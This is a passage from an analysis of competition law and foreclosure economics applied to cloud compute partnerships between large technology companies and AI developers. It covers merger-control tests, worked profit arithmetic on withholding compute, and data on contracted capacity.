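After establishing jurisdiction, the CMA cleared the deal because Pi had few users, had struggled to keep them, and had features that competitors could easily copy. The decision is most useful to regulators as a precedent, since it shows that UK review can still apply when a company doesn't acquire a startup's legal entity.

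Amazon also hired the chief executive and key employees of Adept, another AI startup, and licensed its technology, after which three US senators called for an investigation, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a similar deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid review. The department opened the inquiry soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It could seek fines, though it is unlikely to force Nvidia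 to undo the deal.

Nvidia can answer that the licence is open to others, that Groq survives and that engineers may work where they like. All of this may be true even if Groq is now a much weaker competitor. The department would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger in practice, which is close to what the CMA decided about Inflection. American courts need not follow British reasoning, but the question of what the buyer really gained applies well to American cases too.

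In the US, the Clayton Act covers buying any part of a company's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer doesn't gain control. But buyers generally don't have to report purchases of non-voting shares in advance, and Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are non-voting.

### Europe, and deals below the thresholds

EU merger law requires lasting control, meaning "decisive influence" over a company. This standard is closer to the UK's de facto control than to material influence. Fortune (2024) reported in May that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI because the partnership fell short of a takeover. The European Commission confirmed this in June and turned to whether the exclusivity terms harmed competitors, which it can examine without finding a merger.

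Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review deals that give a company influence well short of control. In November 2023 it decided that Microsoft had gained such influence over OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI did too little business in Germany for the law to apply. It said it might look again if Microsoft's influence grew. In November 2024 it decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger but had too little connection to Germany for the law to apply.

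Some EU countries have tried to get around size thresholds by asking the Commission to review small deals under Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation. Seven countries did so for the Inflection deal. In September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission cannot accept such a request from a country with no power to review the deal itself. The seven countries then withdrew their requests.

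Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup that makes software for managing AI computing jobs, is the test case for the Commission's remaining power to review small deals. Run:ai had almost no revenue, so the deal fell below both the EU and the Italian merger thresholds. But EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Italian law lets the national authority "call in" a smaller deal that poses a concrete risk to competition. The authority called in the purchase and referred it to the Commission, which cleared it without conditions.

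Nvidia sued anyway, presumably with later purchases in mind. *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out two arguments. Nvidia objects that Italy's powers are loosely defined and that Italy used them after the fact. Accepting the referral therefore breached the Illumina judgment and the principle of legal certainty, in Nvidia's view. It also argues that Italy made its request too late. *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* (Boyce, 2026) reports that the judges asked at a hearing in March 2026 why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts. The EU's General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

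The ruling could greatly affect purchases of small AI companies. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about $13 billion. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, points out that Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million, while the EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million.

Call-in powers will matter much less for compute partnerships. They let an authority review deals below the size thresholds, but the Commission would still need to find lasting control before it could treat a supply contract and a non-voting stake as a merger.

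### Influence that grows by contract

Merger law works best when a buyer acquires a company on a particular day and the competition authority can compare the market before and after. Compute partnerships grow through amendments, new loans and larger orders, and often no single step looks like an acquisition.

Anthropic and Amazon's partnership has deepened considerably in this way. Between the CMA's decision in 2024 and autumn 2026, Amazon more than quadrupled its investment, and Anthropic committed to ten years of minimum payments for Amazon's compute. To review the partnership now, the CMA would normally need to identify a recent point at which Amazon acquired material influence. If Amazon had that influence from the start, the CMA is probably too late, as it was with OpenAI.

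Another gap in the dependency test is that an authority applies it to one supplier at a time and treats a non-exclusive contract as evidence against dependency. Anthropic has minimum commitments to three cloud companies, all under non-exclusive contracts. It could rely heavily on the three together without depending on any one of them in the sense the CMA described. The test is partly justified, because having three suppliers gives a developer room to bargain, but a small group of suppliers could still hold much more power over a developer than a review of any one partnership would reveal.

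Google's promised finance comes closer to the CMA's description because some of it depends on Anthropic's compute contracts with other companies. Such a condition may give a lender more power than it needs to protect its investment, which is one of the CMA's signs of influence. But Anthropic had so much cash after its share sale that it would hardly change its strategy for the money Google still had to offer, though the same condition could have been decisive two years earlier.

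The control tests also apply only to a supplier's influence over a developer it has backed. They don't cover a cloud company that controls no developer but gives a preferred one priority access to compute.

### The case for narrow tests

Companies need to know in advance whether they must wait for permission. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that a company can't know "quickly and easily" whether an authority will call in a deal below the thresholds. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* made a similar complaint, describing the dependency test as so vague that it cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer. Mistral had a few dozen employees, and the deal gave Microsoft only the prospect of a stake below 1%. If regulators examine deals this small, other young developers may find it harder to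 raise money, and they have the fewest alternatives to a large backer.

Partnerships also help developers compete. The CMA noted that they can give developers scarce inputs and bring their models to market faster. A test that treated every large supply contract as a merger would slow the deals that help new developers catch up with established ones.

The results so far give some support for caution about intervening. Authorities assessed whether the Inflection and Run:ai deals would harm competition and cleared both. OpenAI negotiated its way out of most of Microsoft's restrictions. But in the most important case, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, no authority ruled on whether the deal harmed competition while it was exclusive.

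Authorities can also use other laws to address the terms of a contract. Macfarlanes argues that the UK's newer powers over large digital companies allow more adaptable solutions than a merger decision, which mostly ends in a yes or a no. These alternatives seem the best reason to keep the control tests fairly narrow. A problem that arises from an exclusivity clause can often be solved by changing the clause, without deciding who controls whom. The four-month deadline is harder to defend, because it protects partnerships that were too small to review when they began but have since become very large.

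The UK government said in March 2025 that it would consult on making the material influence and share of supply tests more predictable for companies, and it opened a consultation in January 2026. For compute partnerships, the most important detail is whether commercial contracts would still count as a source of influence. If only votes and board seats had counted, Microsoft's exclusive supply of compute to OpenAI would have been irrelevant to the CMA's decision.

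## Working out whether a supplier would gain by withholding compute

A supplier can hurt a developer it doesn't control by refusing to sell it compute, delivering late, or charging it more than other customers. Economists call this foreclosure. Under the test competition authorities usually apply, they must find that the supplier could do serious damage by withholding compute (ability), that it would earn more by withholding than by selling (incentive), and that customers would end up with higher prices or worse products (effect).

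A supplier's ability to harm a developer by withholding compute depends on what the developer can buy elsewhere. Losing every supplier at once would stop the developer, but losing one does much less harm if the others have spare capacity and the developer's software runs on their chips.

A supplier's incentive to withhold compute is harder to judge, because withholding it means turning away a paying customer. Economists disagreed for decades about whether that could ever be profitable.

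### The argument that a monopolist profits only once

By the late 1970s, a group of lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago had a simple reason to think a supplier couldn't gain by withholding what it sells. Suppose one company made all the world's AI chips, and developers could earn $100 billion a year by using them. The chip company could set its prices high enough to take almost all of that. If it bought one developer and refused to supply the rest, there would still be only $100 billion to take, and less if the developers it cut off had been better at making products people pay for.

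Hart and Tirole's *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990) quotes the Chicago school's slogan that a supply chain holds "only one monopoly profit". On this view, a supplier that ties itself to a customer probably does so to cut costs, and authorities should leave it alone.

The argument that a supplier gains nothing by withholding compute holds only if the supplier has no competitors and can collect the whole profit through its prices. No cloud company is in that position. Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete for developers' orders, and much of the profit from AI models may end up with the developers. A supplier that collects only part of the profit by selling compute might earn more by favouring its own models, or a developer in which it owns shares.

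### How an exclusive deal can raise a rival's costs

American courts once treated many exclusive deals as harmful because each one took a supplier off the market. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) explain in *Anticompetitive Exclusion* why that was too simple. Suppose ten suppliers each have a gigawatt of compute and ten developers each need one. If one developer signs an exclusive deal with one supplier, the other nine developers lose a supplier but also a competitor for the remaining nine gigawatts, so prices need not change.

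The result is different if the developer signs up three suppliers but uses only one gigawatt. Nine developers then compete for seven gigawatts, and the price goes up. Alcoa, for years the only maker of new aluminium in the US, did something like this. It got electricity companies to promise not to supply power to any other aluminium producer, and apparently bought no power from them. A developer that books more compute than it can use could have a similar effect.

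An exclusive deal can also raise rivals' costs without creating a general shortage, if it ties up the cheapest suppliers. For example, a group of railroads once controlled the only railway bridges across the Mississippi at St Louis. Their competitors had to accept the group's terms or build their own bridge or ferry.

Krattenmaker and Salop would ask whether any such deal unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs and, if so, whether that lets the company behind it raise its own prices. They expected few complaints to pass both steps. The second is hard to pass in AI. If Amazon withheld compute from one developer to help Anthropic, Anthropic still couldn't charge much more while OpenAI and Google sold good substitutes and companies such as Alibaba released models for anyone to download.

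If one supplier stops bidding for a developer's orders, the remaining suppliers face less competition and can charge that developer more, which makes the foreclosure worse. *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) models both the suppliers' reactions and the bargaining over a merger, and shows that foreclosure can still occur.

Hart and Tirole objected that models of this sort rely on the supplier keeping its promise to withdraw. Once the other suppliers have raised their prices, the one that withdrew could undercut them slightly and take back the business. Later models avoid this problem. In the compute market, a supplier can also commit itself by leasing a data centre to a partner for ten years, which makes it unavailable to anyone else.

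### Why a supplier might prefer one customer

Hart and Tirole found a different flaw in the Chicago argument, which is that customers can't trust even a true monopolist to stop selling.

In a hypothetical market where compute costs nothing to produce and the price of AI services is $12 minus the number of units that developers sell, the most anyone can earn is $36, by selling 6 units at $6 each. The supplier would like to sell one developer enough compute for 6 units and charge it the full $36. But after being paid, the supplier could sell a second developer compute for 3 more units, which would lower the price to $3. The second developer would take in $9, nearly all of which the supplier could charge for the compute, while the first would take in only $18 after paying $36.

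The first developer anticipates this and refuses the deal. The supplier then sells each developer enough compute for 4 units, and the price is $4. Total revenue is $32, so the supplier can't collect the whole monopoly profit.

If the supplier buys the first developer, each sale of compute to the second cuts the supplier's own revenue. It therefore sells to no other developer and earns the full $36, while customers pay $6 instead of $4. Exclusion is profitable here because it lets the supplier restrict output.

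An exclusive contract could have the same effect if the developer could enforce it. Hart and Tirole doubted that it usually could, because a buyer has trouble monitoring what its supplier ships to others, and goods can reach a rival through third parties. They also noted that sharing profits has the same effect as a merger in their model, but that a separate company can hide its profits, for example by overpaying for supplies from another business its owners control. Big compute deals are easier to monitor than shipments of cement, since companies usually announce them. Compute partnerships that combine equity stakes, revenue sharing and exclusivity can therefore have some of the effects of a merger.

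Hart and Tirole also studied what happens when suppliers don't have enough for everyone, which is closer to the compute market of 2026. A developer that merges with a supplier is supplied first, and developers without a partner don't get enough. If an excluded developer gives up, the remaining suppliers have fewer customers and may stop investing. Another supplier may therefore merge with the excluded developer to keep it going. The partnerships that cloud companies formed with developers after 2019 look a little like this, although the developers' need for money explains them at least as well.

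This can happen even if nobody wants to harm a rival. In *Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance*, Bolton and Whinston (1993) studied companies that compete for an input in limited supply. They found that when one company integrates with a supplier, it worries less about getting the input, but the others may worry more. The integrated company has more reason to invest in its products and the others have less, so the others are less likely to get the input when it runs short.

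During a shortage, withholding compute harms customers slowly. A chip withheld from one developer still runs for another, so the total amount of AI service may not fall at first. In Hart and Tirole's version of this case, prices rise only if the excluded developer or its supplier leaves the market. An authority that looks for an immediate price rise could therefore miss the problem until fewer developers remain.

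### The arithmetic

Suppose a supplier sells compute to developer B and owns shares in developer A, which competes with B. It also has AI models of its own. If it stops supplying B, three things happen to its profit:

- It loses (1 − r)M. M is the margin it was earning on B's orders, and r is the share of that margin it recovers by selling the capacity to someone else or using it itself.
- It gains sdK through its shares in A. K is the margin that B loses because it has less compute, d is the share of B's lost business that moves to A (the diversion to A), and s is the supplier's stake in A.
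- It gains eK through its own models, where e is the diversion to them.

Withholding pays if sdK + eK is greater than (1 − r)M.

As an invented example, suppose M is $2 billion a year, K is $4 billion, d is 0.4, and the supplier owns 12% of A. A then gains $1.6 billion of margin from B's customers, and the supplier's share of that is $0.19 billion. If the supplier also owns 12% of B, withholding costs it a further $0.48 billion, which is 12% of the $4 billion that B loses.

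| Supplier's position | Cost of withholding | Gain from withholding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resells half (r = 0.5), owns 12% of A | $1.00 billion | $0.19 billion | Loses $0.81 billion |
| The same, and its own models take 30% of B's lost business (e = 0.3) | $1.00 billion | $1.39 billion | Gains $0.39 billion |
| Resells nearly everything (r = 0.95), owns 12% of A | $0.10 billion | $0.19 billion | Gains $0.09 billion |
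| The same, and owns 12% of B too | $0.58 billion | $0.19 billion | Loses $0.39 billion |
| The same, with its own models at e = 0.3 | $0.58 billion | $1.39 billion | Gains $0.81 billion |

The supplier's own models matter far more than its shares in A. The models bring in $1.2 billion and the shares $0.19 billion, because the supplier keeps all of the profit from its own models but only 12% of A's. If half the capacity were resold and the supplier had no models of its own, it would have to own 62.5% of A before withholding became profitable.

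In a shortage, the supplier loses little by turning B away. If its only gain comes from its shares in A, it comes out ahead once it can recover a little over 90% of the lost margin. This is plausible when there is a waiting list, and r can even exceed 1. Short-term compute cost more than compute under long contracts in 2026, so a supplier that took capacity back from a customer on an old contract might have been able to sell it for more. Such a supplier has a reason to turn B away even if it has no stake in A, so the refusal alone is poor evidence of a plan to exclude anyone.

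A shortage also makes K larger. If other suppliers have spare chips, B can replace most of the compute it lost and keep its customers, but it can't if they are sold out. Scarcity therefore increases both a supplier's ability and its incentive to withhold compute, so an analysis done when compute was plentiful may not hold during a shortage.

An investigator would have to estimate each of these amounts. M is the revenue from B minus the costs the supplier avoids by not serving it. Before a data centre is built, those costs include the chips. Afterwards, they are mainly electricity, so leaving a finished building idle is very expensive. Waiting lists and the gap between short-term and contract prices give a rough idea of r. The best evidence for d and e may be what customers did when one developer's service went down or its prices rose.

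The formula also assumes that A earns as much as B did on each customer who moves, and that A has the compute to serve them, which it may have to get from the capacity that the supplier took from B. It leaves out possible damage to the supplier's reputation, since other developers that see B cut off may take their next orders elsewhere. M and K must cover the same period. If B loses compute for one year, it could miss a whole generation of models and lose several years of sales, so comparing M and K over a single year may understate the gain from withholding.

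### Shares in one developer, or in several

Whether the supplier's shares in A carry votes doesn't affect this arithmetic, though it matters a great deal in merger law. The supplier decides for itself whether to sell compute to B, so its shares in A only need to give it part of A's profit. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) distinguishes this financial interest from corporate control. Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic therefore give it as much reason as ordinary shares would to prefer Anthropic to its competitors.

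The incentive to withhold supply also depends on which firm owns shares in the other (Levy, Spiegel and Gilo, 2018, *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure*). A supplier that buys part of a customer bears the whole loss from withholding but shares the gain with the customer's other shareholders. A customer that buys part of a supplier keeps the whole gain, and if it controls the supplier, it can leave most of the loss to the supplier's other shareholders.

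With the invented numbers, if r is 0.5 and the supplier has no models of its own, withholding compute costs the supplier $1 billion and brings A $1.6 billion.

- If one company owned both, it would gain $0.6 billion.
- If the supplier owns 12% of A, it loses $0.81 billion.
- If A owns 12% of the supplier, and that is enough to control it, A gains $1.48 billion.

Levy and colleagues add that the outcome depends partly on who owned the target company beforehand. A supplier that buys into a developer with many small shareholders is unlikely to profit from foreclosure, because too much of the gain goes to those shareholders. It may profit if it buys a large controlling stake and leaves few other shareholders to share the gain.

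In most compute partnerships, a supplier owns a minority of a developer, which is the less worrying arrangement. OpenAI's warrants for up to a tenth of AMD instead let a developer own part of a chip maker. But a tenth of the shares would hardly let OpenAI tell AMD to stop selling to other developers, and without that power the $1.48 billion result doesn't apply. The warrants mainly give OpenAI a reason to buy more from AMD.

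Owning shares in competing developers generally makes a supplier less likely to harm either of them. If it owns the same percentage of A and B, withholding compute from B loses it more on B's shares than it gains on A's, because some of B's customers go to other companies or stop buying. Its shares give it a reason to withhold only if its stake in A multiplied by d is greater than its stake in B. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic. If d is 0.4, as in the example, and Amazon owned more than about 5.8% of OpenAI, withholding compute from OpenAI would lower the combined value of its two holdings. The $35 billion that Amazon may still invest in OpenAI would therefore weaken its reason to favour Anthropic.

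This should somewhat reassure OpenAI and Anthropic, but not a developer in which no supplier owns shares. If B is a small independent company, a supplier with stakes in both leaders has no B shares that could lose value, and it gains whichever leader B's customers move to. In the invented example, if the supplier owns 12% of each leader and all of B's customers move to one or the other, it gains $0.48 billion, two and a half times as much as it would with a stake in A alone.

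### Worse service instead of refusal

A supplier can disadvantage a customer without refusing to sell, by giving it older chips, slower connections between chips, or a later place in the queue. The supplier keeps most of the revenue, and the tactic is hard to prove.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models this choice for companies that sell access to an AI model and also make products with it. The seller decides how good a service to give the product makers that compete with it. It gives them worse service than its own product gets if

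a × m × S × (1 − S + t) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

where

- a is how much a product's quality depends on the AI service behind it,
- m is the seller's margin on its own product,
- S is that product's market share, and t is the share of each competing product,
- p is the price of access,
- ρ is the chance that a competitor enters the market, and η is how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service,
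- q is the quality that competitors receive.

The left side is what the seller gains when customers move to its own product, much like eK above. The right side is the access revenue it loses when competitors leave or never start, much like (1 − r)M. A seller that earns most of its money from selling access therefore has little reason to degrade it. Besanson expects almost no discrimination in Anthropic's consumer business because business customers and the API brought in about 80% of the company's revenue in early 2026.

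Besanson also gives estimates for particular companies, but they are not reliable. The implied gap between the service Google gives itself and the service it gives others is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's inputs are a = 0.80, m = 0.40 and 20 competitors, and with those the formula can't produce a gap larger than about 0.08, whatever the market shares. Besanson describes the estimates as illustrative, and the model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the incentive. The model covers access to AI models, not raw compute, and it has only one supplier, so it leaves out the largest developers' choice between clouds.

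A supplier can treat customers generously until they have built their systems around its service, then let the quality slip until they are nearly indifferent between staying and leaving. A developer that has spent a year adapting its software to one family of chips could be vulnerable to this. If moving would cost $500 million, the supplier can let the service become worth up to $500 million less to the developer before the developer has a reason to leave.

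This would be hard to detect. In early 2026 some software makers thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model had got worse, and suspected that the company had moved compute to newer projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson lists innocent explanations, such as a general lack of capacity or a change in what customers were asking the model to do, and public data can't distinguish these from deliberate neglect.

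Besanson suggests sending identical requests through the seller's own product and through the service it sells to others, at the same time of day, for several months. A similar check on compute would compare delivery dates, chip generations and interruptions across a supplier's customers, but only the supplier or a regulator would have the records.

### What partnerships can do for customers

Ties that can hurt competitors can also lower costs, and the Chicago writers were right that companies often want them for this reason. In compute partnerships, the three main benefits are avoiding a double margin, protecting investment and providing finance.

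A double margin arises when two companies in a chain each add a mark-up. In the invented market with the $12 demand, suppose one supplier charges one developer a price per unit. The supplier's most profitable price is $6. The developer adds its own mark-up and sells 3 units at $9. Together they earn $27. A single company would sell 6 units at $6 and earn $36, so both the owners and the customers would be better off.

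Compute contracts already avoid much of the double-margin problem. A developer that owes a minimum payment pays nothing extra for using another chip until it reaches the minimum, so it has no per-unit mark-up to pass on. Hart and Tirole leave double margins out of their model for a similar reason, since companies in it can agree on a fixed fee as well as a price per unit. A small shareholding wouldn't help much anyway, because a supplier with 12% of a developer takes only 12% of the developer's profit into account when it sets its prices.

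The argument about investment concerns hold-up. After a supplier builds a data centre to suit one developer, the developer may demand a lower price. A supplier that expects this may not build. Long contracts with minimum payments protect the supplier, and owning shares in the developer lets it recover some of what it would lose on the price. Hart and Tirole accept that a merger made to prevent hold-up can increase competition and lower prices.

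How much protection a supplier needs depends on what it builds. A chip designed around one developer's models may be worth little to anyone else. But a supplier can rent ordinary GPUs to other customers, as one cloud company noted in the FTC study, so hold-up is a weak reason for restrictive terms on them. The company's remark also suggests that it expected r to be high, and a supplier loses least by cutting off a customer when r is high.

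Finance is the most convincing benefit, because young developers need far more compute than they can pay for. The FTC's staff saw the developer's promise to spend the money on the investor's own cloud as a way for the investor to limit its possible loss. A cloud company can therefore take a risk that a pension fund wouldn't. But this benefit comes from the money and the committed spending. It is a poor defence of requiring the developer to avoid other clouds or the supplier to serve other developers last, because the companies could get the benefit without either restriction.

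Integration can also cut a company off from better options. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies mergers between a developer and a company that builds products on its model. The merger removes the fee between them but ties the product to that developer's model, even if a competitor's would be cheaper to adapt. Customers benefit when the product maker learns a lot about using a model well by working with it, but the merger can make them worse off when there is little to learn. Developers face a comparable choice with chips. A close tie to one supplier makes more sense for a developer that gets much better at using that supplier's chips over time than for one that could switch without losing much.

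Hart and Tirole concluded that an authority often can't separate these benefits from the harm, since both are greatest in markets with few companies. They suggested looking most closely at deals that involve the largest or lowest-cost companies, and at suppliers that sold a lot to outside companies before the deal. A supplier that already sold mainly to its partner has few outside customers to harm.

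### Suppliers that sell to their rivals

One objection to the idea that suppliers would gain by withholding compute is that the largest ones sell to their competitors. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all supply compute to Anthropic while competing with it in AI models.

A supplier that sells compute to a rival may still do so on unfair terms. In Hart and Tirole's model, a supplier that has merged with one developer may keep selling to another if a less efficient supplier is available. It offers terms just good enough to beat that alternative, so the second developer gets compute but gains nothing from the merged supplier's greater efficiency. To test for this, an authority would need to compare prices and delivery dates across customers, but most contracts keep those secret.

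Microsoft is a good test of the arithmetic because its stake of about 27% in OpenAI is far larger than its investment in Anthropic. If the other invented numbers applied, withholding compute from Anthropic would bring Microsoft about $0.43 billion through OpenAI, and would be profitable if Microsoft recovered more than about 78% of the lost margin. Microsoft was short of capacity in 2026, so it could probably have recovered that much, yet it has a large contract to supply Anthropic.

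The most likely explanation is that refusing wouldn't have hurt Anthropic much. If Anthropic's other suppliers could replace three-quarters of Microsoft's capacity, K would fall to $1 billion and Microsoft's gain to $0.11 billion. Microsoft also needs Claude. In March 2026 it added Claude as an option in Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, and another of its products runs on Anthropic's technology. Besanson attributes this change to competition from Gemini and Claude and to European regulation. A supplier that uses its rival's models in its own products would suffer if the rival ran out of compute, and the formula doesn't include that loss.

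Google has the strongest reason of the three clouds to withhold compute from Anthropic, since it keeps all of Gemini's profit. But it also owns 13.4% of Anthropic. Gemini would have to win 13.4% of any profit Anthropic lost just to offset the fall in Google's share of that profit, before counting the rent Anthropic would have paid Google. That is possible, since the two compete for many of the same business customers. Google's large contract with Anthropic suggests that it expects to earn more by supplying compute than by withholding it, or that it expects Amazon and Microsoft to supply whatever it withholds.

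Evidence from older industries shows that some suppliers favour their own businesses. Levy and colleagues list five studies which found that cable television companies with their own channels tend to exclude other channels. Another study found that an oil refiner charged higher wholesale prices in cities where its own petrol stations faced more competition from independent ones. There is also evidence from railroads that suppliers don't always do this. When it became more likely that Union Pacific would gain control of a smaller railroad, Chicago Northwestern, by buying part of it, Chicago Northwestern's shares rose. If investors had expected Union Pacific to use Chicago Northwestern to shut out other railroads, they would have expected Chicago Northwestern to lose business, and its shares should have fallen.

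After a supplier signs a contract, any incentive to withhold compute mainly affects the decisions the contract leaves open. Amazon and Google would have to breach long contracts to cut Anthropic off, but they have more freedom over which customer gets new chips first and whether to expand a deal. SpaceX has much more freedom, because from early 2027 it can end its contract at short notice. It has little reason to do so while it would struggle to find another tenant for so much capacity and few of Anthropic's customers would switch to SpaceX's own models. That could change within a few months if its models improve or other developers start queuing for its chips.

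## Measuring the effect on which developers scale

If a few large buyers have booked most of the compute capacity due over the next ten years, a new developer may find every supplier sold out, even if all of them would be willing to sell to it. Economists have worked out when long contracts can keep newcomers out of a market in this way, and data on developers' compute give a rough idea of how far this has happened in AI.

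### How long contracts keep others out

In 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained why a buyer might sign a contract that keeps out a cheaper supplier. Suppose a block of compute is worth $100 to a developer and costs the only supplier $50 to provide. A second supplier may turn up later, and its cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100.

With no contract, the second supplier wins the order whenever its cost is below $50, which happens half the time, and competition pushes the price down to about $50. Otherwise, the first supplier charges the full $100. On average, the developer and the first supplier each gain $25.

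Now the first supplier offers a price of $75, with a $50 penalty if the developer buys elsewhere. The developer has no reason to refuse, since it will be $25 better off whatever happens. A developer that switches must pay the penalty, so the second supplier can win the order only by charging $25 or less, which it can afford to do only a quarter of the time. The first supplier makes $25 three times out of four and collects the $50 penalty the rest of the time, an average of $31.25. The gain comes out of the second supplier's profit, and a second supplier with a cost of $40 stays out even though it is cheaper than the first.

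A minimum commitment works much like the penalty. If Anthropic moved work from Amazon to a cheaper newcomer, it would still owe Amazon the minimum. Similarly, a supplier that has promised its capacity to OpenAI would have to break that contract to serve a new developer, so the new developer would have to offer enough to cover the damages too.

If the second supplier is cheaper, the developer and the first supplier could renegotiate to waive the penalty and share the saving. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that renegotiation alone undoes the exclusion. Exclusion returns if investment is also at stake and the newcomer has some market power. These conditions fairly describe a data centre built for one customer.

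*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) studies markets in which no single contract matters much. Suppose there are 100 customers and a new seller must serve at least 15 of them to be efficient. The existing seller needs to sign only 86 to exclusive contracts to keep the new one out. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects the new seller to stay away, and so loses nothing by signing too. All 100 can end up signing, even though each would have preferred that nobody sign.

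Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected part of this analysis in 2000. The original paper attributed exclusion to the customers' failure to coordinate, but that failure is essential only if the seller must offer everyone the same terms. Suppose 100 customers would each lose $14 under the monopoly, the seller would make $10 from each, and 60 signatures would be enough to keep the rival out. Paying all 100 customers $14 each would cost $1,400, more than the $1,000 the monopoly is worth, but paying only 60 of them would cost $840. A seller that can choose whom to pay can therefore exclude its rival even if the customers understand what is going on.

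Signing customers one at a time is even cheaper. Suppose the seller needs 90 signatures out of 100, which would cost $1,260 if it had to pay for them all. If ten customers had already refused, the seller would need everyone else and would give up. If only nine had refused, it would pay the next 65 or so, for about $910. By then it would need so few more that the remaining customers would know it was going to succeed and would sign for nothing. The first customer can work this out. One refusal won't bring the rival in, so refusing is pointless, and the same is true for each customer after that, so the seller pays nobody.

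Laboratory evidence is consistent with the correction. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) had people play a seller and buyers. Letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely if the seller had to make them all the same offer, and more likely if it could make them different offers.

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted the correction in a reply also called *Naked Exclusion* and set out when this kind of exclusion is possible. Companies must need a minimum scale to operate, and the customers or suppliers whom the excluding firm signs up must expect the exclusion to succeed and be unable to act together. Rasmusen and his coauthors added that the three leading US Supreme Court cases on exclusive dealing did not meet these conditions, so it was still unclear whether such exclusion ever happens.

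The compute market meets the conditions better than those cases did. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place, and few data-centre owners could supply a newcomer on their own. An owner that expects the others to lease to OpenAI has little reason to wait for a start-up that may never assemble a full cluster. Owners sign separate contracts on different terms, and competition law would make it risky for them to agree on whom to serve.

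Most compute contracts allow the supplier to serve other developers. They exclude those developers only by using up capacity, and suppliers keep building more. Long contracts are therefore more likely to slow a smaller developer down than to shut it out. In *Naked Exclusion by a Dominant Supplier*, the economist White considers limits on a rival's expansion often more realistic than complete exclusion.

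### How much the two largest buyers have booked

OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of signed AI compute contracts tracked by AIStockWire, a market newsletter. Microsoft follows with $70.9 billion and Meta with $65.2 billion. The tally probably overstates OpenAI and Anthropic's share, because it counts "up to" ceilings in full and leaves out capacity that Google and Amazon build for themselves without a contract.

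Other measures give much lower shares. Anthropic and OpenAI make up about half of a $2 trillion backlog at the big cloud companies, according to a report by The Information relayed in Telecomlive's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI*. Backlog is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned, and it includes orders from ordinary business customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

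Timing explains much of the gap, because the contracts are largely for capacity that doesn't exist yet. MZ (2026), a newsletter writer who spent nine years at Microsoft, mostly selling its cloud services, and still owns its shares, worked this out from Amazon's filings. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the backlog of Amazon's cloud business rose from $195 billion to $496 billion, and the average remaining life of its contracts rose from 4.0 to 6.4 years. For that to happen, the new contracts must have nearly eight years left on average, compared with five for a ten-year contract that the customer used evenly.

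If long contracts shut out smaller developers, the effect should be stronger around 2030 than it was in 2025, when more than half the world's AI compute was outside the five largest laboratories. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow by a third more than everyone else each year double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that growth could stay so fast without a dramatic acceleration of the whole economy.

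The commitments may also be less binding than they look. MZ writes that when a customer used less cloud than it had promised, Microsoft could in principle bill it for the shortfall, but both sides usually used the shortfall as leverage in negotiating the next contract. Microsoft began warning investors of "potential renegotiation of commitments" in the quarter when OpenAI's extra $250 billion commitment entered its accounts. The share of its backlog that it expected to become revenue within a year fell from 40% to 25%, and later recovered to 30%. If OpenAI doesn't need all the capacity it has booked, some of it should come back onto the market.

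Two buyers can raise prices for everyone else well before they hold most of the supply of compute. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Such a rise hurts a developer without much revenue far more than it hurts those two.

### Who had how much compute

Epoch AI has the best comparative figures. It converts each developer's chips into the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used GPU, that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. The figures below are its central estimates for December 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

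| Developer | Main source of compute | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Google | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon and Google | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Its parent, Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX's AI unit (then xAI) | Mostly its own data centres | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

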